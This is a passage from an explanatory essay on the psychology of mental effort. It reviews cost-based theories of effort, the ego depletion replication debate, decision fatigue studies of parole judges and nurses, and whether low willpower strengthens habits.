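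He should concentrate moderately if the chapter is worth 10 and hard if it is worth 20. If browsing takes no control and is worth 2, he should read in either case. But if the effort cost of concentrating doubled, the most he could gain on balance from the chapter worth 10 would be 1, so he would browse instead, even though following the chapter would be as rewarding as before.

If the chapter worth 10 were harder, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, high concentration would now be best for it, but its EVC would be only 1, so he would again prefer to browse. People should therefore try harder as a task gets more difficult, until it is no longer worth doing. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) describes a 2008 experiment that fits this prediction, though it tested an older theory. People's cardiovascular response, a sign of effort, rose as a mental task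 went from easy to moderate to hard, but they stopped trying when the task was impossible.

The value of an outcome also depends on what it leads to:

Value(outcome) = ImmediateReward(outcome) + γ × maxᵢ EVC(signalᵢ, outcome)

The last term is the best EVC available once the person reaches that outcome. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much that future value counts now. A slow first chapter might give an immediate reward of 1 but lead to a story with an EVC of 10. Following the chapter is then worth 10 if γ is 0.9 but only 4 if γ is 0.3. At 4, no level of concentration in the table beats browsing, so the reader would never reach the part he would enjoy.

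Shenhav and colleagues propose that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, carries out this calculation. In one experiment they cite, its activity rose with both the incentive and the difficulty of the task. They infer the cost of control from experiments in which people avoid demanding tasks, so their theory explains how the cost affects decisions but not why it exists. The theory is compatible with both the opportunity-cost account and accounts based on the physical workings of the brain.

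### Fuel and by-products

An early physical account held that mental effort uses up glucose. *When do we experience effort?* (Holton and Holton, 2026), a philosophical paper, notes that researchers have since challenged the evidence for this. A newer account concerns glutamate, a chemical messenger that brain cells release when people exert control. Glutamate can be toxic if it builds up outside the cells, so the brain has to clear it away, for example during sleep. Antonius Wiehler and colleagues linked this build-up to people becoming less willing to do certain tasks, but not to how much effort they felt. If the account is right, glutamate build-up may reduce wanting without causing the unpleasant feeling of effort.

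On a physical account, how hard reading feels should depend mainly on how much demanding work the person has already done, while on the opportunity-cost account it should depend on what else he could be doing. Hiding the phone should make reading easier if the difficulty comes from a missed opportunity, but should help little if it comes from a buildup of glutamate. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* treats energy use, missed opportunities and limited processing capacity as compatible explanations, and adds that the parts of the brain devoted to effort gradually weaken with use. Several of these explanations may well be right, but a theory that includes all of them is hard to disprove unless it also predicts when each one matters.

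### Whether costs explain the feeling

Holton and Holton argue that the feeling of effort does not measure cost. They imagine someone who has to read a difficult book for a book club. Reading is worth 10 to her and television 5, and at first the reading feels effortful. Half an hour later, the book has turned out so good that reading it is worth 15, and it no longer feels effortful. Television is still worth 5, so she is giving up as much as before. To explain the change, a cost theorist has to say that effort depends on the value of the alternative relative to that of the book.

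Cycling up a steep hill to a friend's party doesn't fit that rule. Suppose the party is worth 10 and the climb costs 5. If the cyclist hears on the way that Beyoncé has turned up, the party might be worth 1,000, which would make the cost of the climb trivial by comparison, but pushing the pedals would still feel hard. Holton and Holton conclude that cost theories use a relative cost for the book and an absolute one for the hill, so they don't really unify mental and physical effort. This is a good objection to theories that try to explain both kinds with one cost. It is weaker against Kurzban and colleagues, who set out to explain mental effort, since aching legs may be unpleasant for a different reason.

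Their other objection is that many costs affect decisions without making anything feel effortful. A child who watches television instead of doing homework risks a rebuke from the teacher, but watching doesn't feel like an effort. Kurzban and colleagues could answer that television leaves most of the child's limited mental capacity free. That answer is harder to give for Holton and Holton's example of two partners having a furious argument, because arguing presumably takes a good deal of thought. Both partners may know that the argument is pointless and that they could be doing something better, yet carrying on feels easy and stopping takes effort.

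They propose instead that people feel effort when they resist a signal that pushes them towards some behaviour, such as hunger, pain, frustration or temptation. Someone who spends two hours failing to fix a laptop feels effort while resisting the urge to give up. Once he gives up, he is still frustrated but no longer feels the effort. This also explains why a girl absorbed in a demanding video game would find it harder to stop for supper than to keep playing. It could also apply to Alexander on Reddit, who may have found it hard to stop browsing even though browsing wasn't much fun.

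Holton and Holton acknowledge that the proposal needs a way to identify these signals that doesn't rely on resisting them feeling effortful, since otherwise it would be circular. This is straightforward for hunger and pain, but harder for their explanation of procrastination, in which someone spends 45 minutes on emails and tea before starting a manuscript, then works on it happily all day. They suggest that a signal holds people back from committing to long activities, because becoming absorbed in one means missing other opportunities. That would fit the idea that switching activities has a fixed cost, but nobody has identified the signal.

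The two sides also disagree about habit. Maramotti, Parr and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding mechanisms of voluntary engagement of mental effort using active inference*, define effort as the difference between what a task requires and what a person would do out of habit. By this definition, a stronger browsing habit makes reading more effortful. Holton and Holton give the example of someone who is walking to a bar with a colleague and turns towards home out of habit. Once the colleague points out the mistake, correcting it takes no effort. They think a habit such as smoking is hard to resist because of the craving that comes with it. If so, a man who opens Reddit out of habit should find it easy to close once he notices, unless he also craves the next post. This agrees with the laboratory finding that most effects of practice disappear within a few seconds.

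### Whether mental effort feels bad

Most experiments on effort record what people choose, which measures wanting. To find out how effort feels, David and colleagues combined studies that had used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire completed after a task. People rate how hard they had to work to reach their level of performance and, in a separate item, how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they felt. The researchers used the second rating to measure unpleasant feelings.

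The team started with the most recent studies and worked backwards until a deadline they had set in advance. The analysis covered 170 samples, 358 tasks and 4,670 people, all from articles published in 2019 and 2020. The tasks included simulated missions for fighter pilots, operations on real patients and a virtual-reality game about escaping from prison.

On a 100-point scale, each extra point of average effort went with 0.85 points more frustration (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96). The researchers tested 15 characteristics of the tasks and participants that might change this slope, and only the continent mattered. The slope was lower in Asia than in Europe or North America, but still clearly positive. It was about the same for people doing work they had trained for as for people doing something unfamiliar.

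David and colleagues conclude that mental effort is inherently unpleasant. The result is impressively consistent, but the analysis compares averages for different tasks, so it doesn't show that a person becomes more frustrated by trying harder at the same task. The cause could also run the other way, if people who feel annoyed infer that they must have worked hard. And since most participants received the same payment however hard they worked, those with demanding tasks may have felt underpaid. David and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They largely ruled out the possibility that the result arises because some people give high ratings to everything, since even an extremely strong tendency to do so produced an average slope of only about 0.07 in simulations.

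Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026) object in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?* that the effort item measures how difficult a task is rather than how intensely people think. The item's wording supports them, because someone who struggles to reach a mediocre score has had to work hard for it. A chess player who thinks intensely about a position she understands might answer differently. The frustration item makes the problem worse, because people who do badly often feel insecure and discouraged because of their score.

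Grund and colleagues also point out that the studies may not have included mental activities that people chose to start. Theories of intrinsic motivation predict that more effort should go with fewer unpleasant feelings in such activities. David and colleagues had anticipated a similar objection and found that effort was just as frustrating in tasks that gave people more control. But in one of their examples, participants could choose their route in a driving simulator, and they still hadn't chosen to do the driving task itself. The meta-analysis therefore gives good evidence that difficult assigned tasks are frustrating, but much weaker evidence about activities people do for fun, such as crosswords. David and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

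Effort and unpleasantness can also move in opposite directions during an assigned task. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, people rated both while doing a demanding memory task. Changes in the two ratings were correlated (0.46), but effort ratings tended to fall during the task while discomfort ratings rose. Only discomfort predicted whether people were willing to do the task again. This suggests that people may put off reading a book because they expect it to be unpleasant, rather than because it takes work.

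### Enjoying something despite the effort

Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola named the "effort paradox" in 2018. People usually choose the easier of two ways to get the same thing, but they also climb mountains, do puzzles and value things more when they have worked for them. External rewards can't explain all of this. *More Effort, Less Fatigue* notes that there is usually nothing to win by finishing a crossword or a Sudoku.

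David and colleagues argue that people enjoy demanding activities such as chess despite the effort. The pleasure of winning, improving and feeling competent can outweigh the unpleasantness of thinking hard. Some people say they enjoy demanding thought in general, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. David and colleagues suggest that these people care more about such rewards, or get them more often because they are good at the activities, and predict that they still find the effort itself unpleasant.

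Audiffren and André (2025), in *The effort hypothesis at the heart of the virtuous circle*, argue instead that people avoid effort that seems wasted, not effort itself. In their view, effort is costly but not necessarily unpleasant. Both views predict that people will work hard when the reward is large enough, so choices alone can't show which is right. To distinguish them, one would have to make chess easier without making winning less satisfying, then see whether people enjoyed it more. This is difficult because part of the satisfaction may come from beating a hard opponent.

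If David and colleagues are right, a person can want an activity less than its overall enjoyment would justify. Suppose an evening with a book gives someone 8 units of pleasure and 3 of unpleasant effort, while browsing gives him 4 of pleasure and no effort. The book is better by 5 to 4, so he would choose it if he weighed everything correctly. But most of the effort comes in the first few pages and most of the pleasure comes later. If he counts the effort in full and the book's pleasure at half, the book is worth only 1 to him, while browsing is still worth 4 because its pleasure starts at once. He would then want to browse even though he would enjoy the book more, as Alexander did.

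### Valuing what took work

Effort can also make its result seem better afterwards. David and colleagues describe the long-standing idea of effort justification, in which people who have endured something unpleasant for a goal infer that the goal must have been valuable. A well-known example is the IKEA effect, the tendency to value things more after assembling them oneself. Someone who found a bookcase tedious to build might therefore still like it more than a better one from a shop.

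The effect may depend on who benefits. *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self* reports signs of effort justification when people worked for their own reward, but not when they worked for someone else's. When the reward went to someone else, effort still made it less attractive after the work was over. One proposed explanation is that people find it unfair to work hard while someone else gets the money.

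In these cases, it matters when one measures liking. A hiker may be miserable for most of a climb, remember it as a wonderful day, and sign up for another. He wants to climb more than he enjoys climbing, but his wanting may match how much he enjoys having done it. That later pleasure is real and may last for years, so his mood on the mountain doesn't show that he shouldn't have gone.

### Learning to want effort

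Some people may want effort for its own sake because it has been rewarded in the past. The psychologist Robert Eisenberger called this learned industriousness. If reward repeatedly follows hard work, the feeling of working hard may itself become rewarding, just as money becomes rewarding because of what it buys.

In a 1979 experiment by Eisenberger, five rats had to run back and forth in an alley five times to get a reward, while another five had to do it only once. The rats that had worked harder then put more effort into a different task, pressing a lever. The groups were tiny, but Eisenberger's 1992 review covered about 100 studies, many of which found similar results. Most of them used hungry animals.

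Rewarding people for completing a hard task leaves open whether they learn to value the effort or the success. *The pleasure of effort* describes recent experiments that rewarded effort independently of success. Participants did memory tasks of varying difficulty while the researchers recorded cardiovascular signs of how hard they were trying. The rewards depended on these signs rather than on performance. Participants whose effort had earned rewards were more likely to take on effortful tasks later.

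But many people who appear to seek effort may have other motives. In an earlier experiment by Cuevas Rivera and colleagues, a quarter of participants chose to sort numbers even when it earned them no extra money. Some said afterwards that they found the task interesting, wanted to stay in practice, or didn't want to sit and wait. In *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, most people preferred an easy task, but some chose a harder one at times, especially when the reward was larger. How much the harder task slowed people down helped predict whether they chose it, so some who seemed to seek effort may have found the task less demanding than others did.

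In *Choices favoring cognitive effort in a foraging environment decrease*, Toro-Serey, Kane and McGuire (2021) tested whether mental effort is attractive in itself. In their first experiment, 84 people received a series of offers of 4, 8 or 20 cents. To earn the money, one group had to switch rapidly between three mental tasks, another had to squeeze a grip device at a fifth of their maximum strength, a third had to squeeze it very lightly, and a fourth only had to wait. Anyone could skip an offer and move on to the next.

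Skipping small offers could earn people more because time was limited. In one condition, earning an offer took ten seconds and reaching the next took six. Not counting the brief screens between offers, someone who accepted everything would earn about 40 cents a minute, while someone who skipped the 4-cent offers would earn about 44. People doing mental tasks accepted more offers than would have earned them the most, while those who waited or squeezed hard accepted fewer. Mental effort seems to have made the money more attractive.

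In the second experiment, the same people encountered mental tasks, squeezing and waiting in turn. They accepted more of the mental offers at first, but this preference disappeared with experience. Toro-Serey and colleagues conclude that people did not value the mental effort itself, because if they had, the preference should have lasted. They suggest that the mental tasks made time seem to pass more quickly, and that people corrected this impression once they could compare the tasks with squeezing and waiting.

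Comparison also makes effort less appealing in charitable giving. Toro-Serey and colleagues cite a study by Olivola and Eldar Shafir in which people donated more for a strenuous event, such as a run, than for a picnic when they considered only one of them, but preferred the picnic when they could choose between the two. A hard book might likewise appeal to someone planning a quiet evening, but less so once his phone is in his hand.

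Even where learned industriousness is real, most of the evidence concerns what animals and people do rather than how they feel. Eisenberger's rats worked harder, but nobody measured whether they minded the work less. Rewarding effort may therefore make people want it without making them like it. Someone whose hard work has always earned praise might keep choosing difficult books over easier ones that he would enjoy more. Unlike Alexander, he would be drawn to the effort, so making the difficult book easier to reach would not narrow the gap between what he wants and what he likes.

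## Whether willpower runs out, and what that does to choice

People seem less willing to make an effort after a hard day. Someone who would happily start a difficult book on Saturday morning may look at his phone instead on Tuesday night. A common explanation is that he has used up his willpower, and many psychologists believed this for about twenty years.

In the strength model, self-control is like a muscle that tires with use and recovers with rest. Every act of self-control, such as sticking to a diet, hiding irritation or concentrating in a dull meeting, uses the same limited capacity and leaves less for the others. The resulting weakened state is called ego depletion. Researchers have run more than 1,000 studies of ego depletion, but they still disagree about whether it exists.

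### Radishes and chocolate

The best-known experiment is in *Ego Depletion* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 1998). The researchers asked 67 students to skip a meal and come to the laboratory for what they said was a study of taste. The room smelled of freshly baked chocolate biscuits, and the table held a bowl of biscuits and chocolates and a bowl of radishes. One group had to eat a few radishes but no chocolate, a second had to eat chocolate but no radishes, and a third saw no food. The experimenter left each student in the first two groups alone with the food for about five minutes and watched through a one-way mirror. None of them ate the food they had been told to leave.

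The students then tried to trace geometric figures without lifting the pencil or retracing a line. The figures were impossible to trace this way, and the researchers measured how long each student kept trying. Those who had eaten radishes gave up after an average of about 8 minutes, compared with 19 minutes for those who had eaten chocolate and 21 minutes for those who had seen no food. The radish group also made fewer attempts, an average of 19, compared with 33 or 34 in the other two groups.

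Most later experiments have the same two-task design. One group does a task that needs self-control, a comparison group does an easier version, and then both groups do a second task that also needs self-control. The depletion effect is how much worse the first group does on the second task.

The researchers measured persistence and inferred a loss of capacity from it. Baumeister explained in the magazine The Psychologist that it takes self-discipline to keep trying when one could stop and do something more pleasant. But persistence also depends on how much a person wants to succeed. A hungry student who has watched a plate of biscuits go to waste may feel he has already done enough for the experimenter. The result therefore doesn't show whether students stopped because they couldn't go on or because they no longer saw a reason to.

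### From a large effect to almost none

Researchers compare the results of such experiments using a standardised effect size:

d = (average of comparison group − average of depleted group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individuals within a group differ. If d is 0, a randomly chosen depleted person has a 50% chance of doing worse than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group. If d is 0.62, the chance is about 67%, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

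In *Ego depletion and the strength model of self-control* (2010), Martin Hagger and colleagues combined 198 tests from 83 published studies and found an average effect size of 0.62, with a confidence interval of 0.57 to 0.67. They calculated that it would take more than 50,000 unpublished experiments with an average effect of zero to cancel out this result.

That calculation is less reassuring than it sounds, because journals prefer significant results and small studies reach significance only when the effect looks large. With 20 people in each group, a result is significant only if d is at least 0.64. If journals published only the significant results from experiments of that size, the published average would be above 0.64 even if depletion did not exist. Many depletion experiments were about that small. According to Replication Index's *Beyond Carter et al. (2019)* (2025), 39% of the studies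 in one large collection had fewer than 40 participants and 52% had between 40 and 100.

Carter and McCullough (2014), in *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control*, tried to correct for this after failing to produce the effect in their own laboratory. Their main method relates each study's effect to its standard error (SE), which is larger in smaller studies:

d = b₀ + b₁ × SE

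The intercept b₀ is the effect expected in a study so large that its standard error is zero. Suppose studies with a standard error of 0.3 find an average effect of 0.6, and studies with a standard error of 0.1 find 0.2. A line through these two points has an intercept of zero, so selective publication could account for the whole effect. When Carter and McCullough applied the method to Hagger's data, the corrected effect was no different from zero.

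In *A series of meta-analytic tests of the depletion effect*, Carter, Kofler and colleagues (2015) repeated the analysis with a new collection that included many unpublished experiments. The average effect was 0.43 before correction, but after correction they again found very little evidence of an effect.

The straight-line correction tends to underestimate real effects, which is why Carter and McCullough also describe a version that uses the square of the standard error. Small studies might also find larger effects for reasons other than bias, for instance because it is easier to give 40 people a long, demanding task than 400. Inzlicht, Gervais and Berkman (2015) argued in *Bias-correction techniques alone cannot determine the size of the ego depletion effect* that such statistics could not settle the question. Settling it required new experiments with many participants and an analysis plan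 fixed in advance.

Hagger organised the first of these, *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016). Twenty-three laboratories tested 2,141 people and found an effect of 0.04, with a margin of error from −0.07 to 0.15. In the first task, participants responded to the letter "e" in words on a screen, and the depletion group followed more complicated rules.

Supporters of the strength model objected to this task. Discover's *The End of Ego-Depletion Theory?* reports that Baumeister had suggested it himself but was never keen on it. Dang (2016), in a commentary on the project, pointed out that the replication skipped the habit-forming stage, so participants had less to resist. In the original version, people cross out every "e" on a page until this becomes a habit, and only then get new rules that require them to hold back.

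In *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid this kind of dispute by having depletion specialists propose the tasks. Thirty-six laboratories each used one of two procedures, testing 3,531 people in total. In one procedure, participants crossed out every "e", then either continued or switched to harder rules, and finally tried to trace figures, most of which were impossible. In the other, they wrote a story about a trip, with or without a ban on words containing the letters A and N. They then estimated quantities such as the number of seeds in a watermelon, which is supposed to take controlled thinking.

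The overall effect was 0.06 and not significant. The data were about four times as likely if there were no effect as if there were one of around 0.3. In the tracing task, which resembles the one in the 1998 radish experiment, the depleted group gave up after 985 seconds and the comparison group after 1,012. The difference was 27 seconds, compared with more than ten minutes in 1998.

Making the first task harder did not produce a larger effect either. People found restricted writing far more difficult and effortful than unrestricted writing (d = 3.09), but their later estimates were no worse (d = 0.01). The letter-crossing rules increased difficulty much less (d = 0.46), and the later effect was, if anything, larger (d = 0.12). The comparison is imperfect because the second tasks also differed, and people may be more willing to give up on a puzzle than to guess badly.

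Vohs and colleagues excluded 30% of participants under rules they had set beforehand, many more than they expected. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that the experiment doesn't settle whether ego depletion exists. The experiment does show that if these well-established tasks have an effect, it is too small to detect reliably with 40 or even 100 participants, the sample sizes of most studies in the literature.

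Two other large datasets gave similar results. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* reports no sign of depletion in data from Many Labs 3, a project that ran several psychology experiments at many sites. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), led by Junhua Dang, used the Stroop colour-naming task with 1,775 people across 12 laboratories. The effect was statistically significant but small, with an effect size of 0.10, or 0.16 without participants who might have responded at random.

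### Thirty minutes instead of five

Dang suspected that the first task was usually too short. So in *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (2025), Dang, Xiao and colleagues gave participants 30 to 40 minutes of a demanding antisaccade task, in which something flashes on one side of the screen and people must resist a strong reflex and look the other way. Participants then did a Go/No-go task, pressing a key at some signals and holding back at others. The researchers tested 2,078 people in 14 samples, some in laboratories and some online. The depletion effect was between 0.31 and 0.35 and hardly varied between samples.

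| Project | People | First task | Effect size (d) | Chance that a depleted person does worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* | 2,141 | Finding letters on a screen | 0.04 | 51% |
| *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* | 1,775 | Stroop task | 0.10 | 53% |
| Vohs and colleagues | 3,531 (2,461 analysed) | Crossing out letters or restricted writing | 0.06 | 52% |
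| Dang and colleagues | 2,078 | 30–40 minutes of looking away from flashes | 0.31–0.35 | 59–60% |

In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister treats the new result as settling the argument. He calls depletion one of the best-replicated findings in social psychology, with hundreds of significant results in its favour and almost none in the opposite direction. If the successes were luck, he argues, an equal number of studies should have found that depleted people do better. He counts two of the multi-laboratory projects as complete successes and two as partial ones, and says most failures occurred because the experimenters did not deplete their participants.

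The argument about luck doesn't account for how researchers and journals choose what to publish. As Carter and McCullough explain, when a field strongly expects an effect in one direction, null and opposite results are both likely to stay unpublished. A researcher whose depleted participants did better might well assume something had gone wrong.

Baumeister also says that an editor made one team feature a failed analysis and hide a successful one in an online supplement. He appears to mean the project by Vohs and colleagues, but its published abstract reports both analyses, which found similar effects of 0.06 and 0.08.

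His point about failed manipulations is more serious. In the Vohs project, the depletion group found the first task much more effortful than the control group did but reported only slightly more fatigue (d = 0.24), and the depletion effect was larger among participants who reported more fatigue. But participants rated their fatigue after finishing both tasks, so some who had given up early may have called themselves tired to explain why. Researchers also risk circular reasoning if they decide that a task was not depleting because no effect followed, so they need separate evidence that people were depleted.

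Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist who once worked on depletion and later became a critic, accepts the new result but not Baumeister's reading of it. In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, he calls the evidence about as convincing as psychology gets, but argues that it shows ordinary mental fatigue, which researchers have studied for over a century. The original claim of the strength model was the more surprising one that a few minutes of resisting a biscuit could weaken a special capacity for self-control. The new experiment doesn't support that claim, or the many studies that relied on it to explain prejudice, impulse buying and much else. Inzlicht also calculates that a study using Dang's method would need about 320 people, far more than most of the older studies had.

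The two now disagree less than their titles suggest. Baumeister calls depletion a kind of fatigue and complains that the 2016 project cut short the part that tires people out. Inzlicht is right that this is a large retreat. If it takes half an hour of intense concentration to produce a moderate effect, refusing a biscuit at work probably doesn't affect what someone does that evening, but a full day of difficult work might.

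### Unable, unwilling or tired

People may do worse after sustained effort because they have used up a capacity, because they now want different things, or because they are tired and so find effort more costly. All three explanations are often called depletion, and a drop in performance alone doesn't show which one applies.

The linear formula for effort discounting, V = R − kE, helps distinguish the three explanations. If a capacity has run down, the person can no longer supply as much effort E as before, however attractive the reward R. If his motivation has shifted, R has fallen for duties and risen for pleasures. If tiredness makes effort more costly, k has risen and everything demanding has lost value, including things he would enjoy. Most experiments measured only work on a dull task, which would fall in all three cases.

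Early evidence challenged the capacity claim. In 2003, Mark Muraven and Elisaveta Slessareva found that depleted people did as well as others when they had a good enough reason to try, which they could not have done if they had no willpower left. Baumeister and his colleagues therefore revised the theory, and *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024) now describes depleted people as saving what remains of a limited energy for what matters, rather than having run out.

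This revision fits the evidence better but makes the theory harder to test, since a person who saves his energy for important things looks much like one who is simply less motivated. However, Baumeister says that people who exert themselves for a reward are even more depleted afterwards, whereas a change in motivation alone would not have this effect. This prediction could distinguish the two explanations, but the experiments behind it mostly used the short first tasks that have since failed in large replications.

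Inzlicht and Brandon Schmeichel proposed the motivational account in *What Is Ego Depletion?* (2012). They argued that after exerting self-control, people become less motivated to restrain themselves and more motivated to indulge, and that their attention moves from signs that they should hold back to signs of reward. In later work with Neil Macrae, they described this as a shift from "have-to" tasks to "want-to" tasks.

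The large experiments give this account little direct support. When Vohs and colleagues asked people how motivated they had been on the second task, the depleted group averaged 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the comparison group averaged 5.14. This is weak evidence against the account, because people may be reluctant to admit that they stopped trying, and because the study found hardly any depletion effect to explain.

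Mlynski, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Control Following Prior Exertion*, compared the two accounts more directly by measuring effort through blood pressure, which rises when the heart contracts harder to meet a challenge. One group did three demanding mental tasks for seven minutes each, while the other watched nature films and did easy sums. All 172 participants then did 200 trials of a Stroop task, and half of the participants earned two cents for each correct answer.

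If motivation had shifted, the tired people who earned nothing should have tried least. *Strength Model of Self-Regulation as Limited Resource* (Baumeister and Vohs, 2016) had suggested instead that depleted people can compensate by working harder when it matters, so the tired people who were earning money should have tried hardest. Neither happened, as blood pressure rose by about 4 to 5 points in the paid groups and 1.5 in the unpaid ones, whether or not people had done the demanding tasks. Performance was also the same. Among unpaid participants, the conflicting words added 12.05 percentage points of errors for the tired group and 12.08 for the others.

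The demanding tasks in Mlynski and colleagues' experiment did tire people, who reported much more mental fatigue after them (d = 0.90). But the experiment is weaker evidence against depletion than it seems. Only 85 people were unpaid, and the result is compatible with an effect as large as 0.37, a range that includes the effect Dang found. Payment also raised effort without improving performance, so performance may not have fallen when people tried less, either.

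Evidence for the fatigue account comes from longer sessions. In 2022, Antonius Wiehler, Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues had 40 people do either hard or easy versions of memory and task-switching exercises for more than six hours. Between blocks, the participants made choices about money, such as between a small sum now and a larger one later, or between a small sum for little effort and a larger one for more. Those doing the hard exercises increasingly chose money that came sooner or took less work. The same study found a build-up of glutamate in the part of the brain that people use for control.

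Wiehler's experiment comes closest to showing that k rises, because it measured what people were willing to do rather than how well they performed. Participants could still choose the demanding options, and often did. Both groups spent the same time in the laboratory, so the experiment also separates the effect of hard work from that of long work. But the groups were small, and the glutamate finding is only a correlation. The shift towards immediate money may also reflect growing impatience, which isn't the same as minding effort more.

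Erica Ordali and colleagues reported a different change in the brain in 2024. After 45 minutes of tasks that required self-control, participants' frontal brain areas showed slow waves typical of sleep, although they were awake. They then behaved more aggressively in economic games, with a peaceful cooperation rate of 41%, compared with 86% among people who had done easier tasks. This suggests that parts of the brain can become less responsive after intense use, which would make fatigue more than a matter of attitude. But the games tested how people treat each other, and the researchers did not measure how much participants wanted to avoid effort. The behavioural difference is also far larger than the effect Dang found after a similar length of time, so it would be wise to wait for a replication.

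Fatigue is the best supported of the three accounts, at least for people who have worked hard for half an hour or more. If tiredness instead shifted motivation from duties to pleasures, tired people should pick up an enjoyable book at the end of the day, which would bring wanting closer to liking. But if fatigue makes effort count more heavily against an activity, they may leave the book closed even though they would enjoy it and nobody is making them read it.

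### Judges, nurses and doctors

Even a long laboratory session is a poor imitation of a working day, so researchers have looked in real workplaces for decision fatigue, the idea that making many decisions wears people down until they choose whatever is easiest. The most famous evidence comes from a 2011 study by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso, who analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. The judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of a session, but hardly ever by the end. After a meal break, the rate returned to about 65%. Danziger and his colleagues suggested that tired judges fell back on the default of leaving the prisoner where he was.

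The explanation depends on the order of cases being unrelated to their merits. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard found that it wasn't. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners won about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Danziger's team replied that the pattern remained when they accounted for legal representation.

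Andreas Glöckner raised another problem in 2016. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes, compared with five for unfavourable ones. A judge who wants to stop for lunch on time may put off a case that looks long until afterwards. The cases just before the break would then be mostly quick refusals. Glöckner's simulations showed that such planning could produce much of the decline without any judge becoming tired or harsh.

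The size of the effect in the parole study is a reason to doubt that fatigue caused it. In Dang's experiment, a person tired by half an hour of hard concentration had a 59% or 60% chance of doing worse than a rested one. In the parole study, a few hours of hearings supposedly made judges who usually granted parole almost never grant it. A difference that large more likely reflects which cases the judges heard, so the study is weak evidence that mental fatigue changes decisions.

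Medical records offer better tests because they contain many more decisions. Baumeister and Inzlicht both cite findings that doctors prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics late in a session and that hospital staff clean their hands less often towards the end of a shift. Baumeister attributes these findings to depletion, and Inzlicht attributes them to fatigue. They could also be due to neither, since patients who come late in the day may differ from those who come early, and a doctor who is running behind has less time to explain why a cold doesn't need antibiotics.

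In 2025, David Andersson and colleagues published a study designed to avoid such problems, using records from a Swedish medical advice line where nurses decide how urgently each caller needs care. Because calls go to whichever nurse is free, nurses at the end of a long stretch get much the same mix of callers as nurses just back from a break. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance. If decision fatigue were real, nurses who had worked longer should have relied more on easy or cautious answers, but they did not, and the data strongly favoured no effect.

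Together with the criticisms of the parole study, this finding seriously weakens the case that ordinary decisions wear people out. It doesn't rule out people getting tired at work. Trained nurses follow set questions, take breaks and know that a mistake could harm someone, all of which may protect their decisions. Someone choosing how to spend an evening has no procedure to follow and little at stake. The finding fits the view that tired people can still do what matters to them but are less inclined to do other things, though it would fit equally well if the nurses were not very tired.

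### Whether low willpower strengthens habits

If self-control does weaken, people should fall back on their good habits as well as their bad ones. David Neal, Wendy Wood and Aimee Drolet made this prediction in 2013, reasoning that someone too depleted to choose deliberately will repeat whatever he usually does.

One paper reported five studies suggesting that people rely more on their habits, wanted or unwanted, when they have little willpower. In one study, students performed more of their usual habits during exam weeks, whether that meant eating a healthy breakfast or eating pastries. In another, people spent some days using their non-dominant hand for everyday tasks, which was meant to drain their willpower. They performed both wanted and unwanted habits more on those days. Two laboratory experiments gave similar results, and the last study found the same pattern in people who generally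 had little self-control.

*Ego Depletion Induces Mental Passivity* (2017) argues that depletion mainly makes people passive, so they give up active control and let automatic processes take over. An experiment in the original 1998 paper by Baumeister and colleagues tested this in a situation that resembles half an hour on Reddit. After a demanding or an easy letter-crossing task, people watched a very boring film of a blank wall and could stop whenever they liked. Those who had done the demanding task watched for longer than the others when they had to press a button to stop, but stopped sooner when they had to hold the button down to keep watching. They seemed to choose whichever option required no action, even when that meant watching more of a film they were unlikely to enjoy.

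That finding would explain why people carry on with things they don't like, but it depends on the same letter-crossing task that had almost no effect on self-control in the much larger project by Vohs and colleagues. The experiments by Neal, Wood and Drolet have a similar weakness. Their explanation requires the first task to lower self-control, and lower self-control to then increase habitual behavior. If the task has only a tiny effect on self-control, its effect on habits should also be tiny.

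Suppose the first task lowers self-control by 0.3 standard deviations, as in Dang's experiment, and each standard deviation of lost self-control increases habitual behaviour by half a standard deviation. Habitual behaviour should rise by 0.15 standard deviations, and an experiment would need about 1,400 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. If self-control instead fell by the 0.06 that Vohs and colleagues found, the expected rise would be only 0.03, and the experiment would need about 35,000 people. The figure of half a standard deviation is a guess, and the calculation assumes that the first task affects habits only through self-control. But small experiments that repeatedly find such an effect have probably overestimated it or picked up something else.

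The exam study doesn't have this problem, because weeks of revision could tire people even if five minutes of letter-crossing can't. But exams also leave students less time, so they may eat the usual breakfast because it is quick and takes no thought. They may also spend more time at home, surrounded by their usual cues. Either change would make students act on habit more often without any loss of willpower. The study of people with generally low self-control is even harder to interpret, because they may differ from others in how many habits they have and how regular their lives are.

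Hand-washing in hospitals fits the prediction poorly. For experienced staff it is a well-practised response to a clear cue, such as entering a patient's room, so this good habit should survive a long shift or even become more frequent. Instead, staff wash their hands less as the shift goes on. Perhaps they are busier by then, or perhaps hand-washing never became fully automatic and still takes a little effort, in which case tiredness would discourage it as it would any small chore. A good habit may therefore need to be almost effortless to benefit from tiredness in the way Neal and his colleagues describe.

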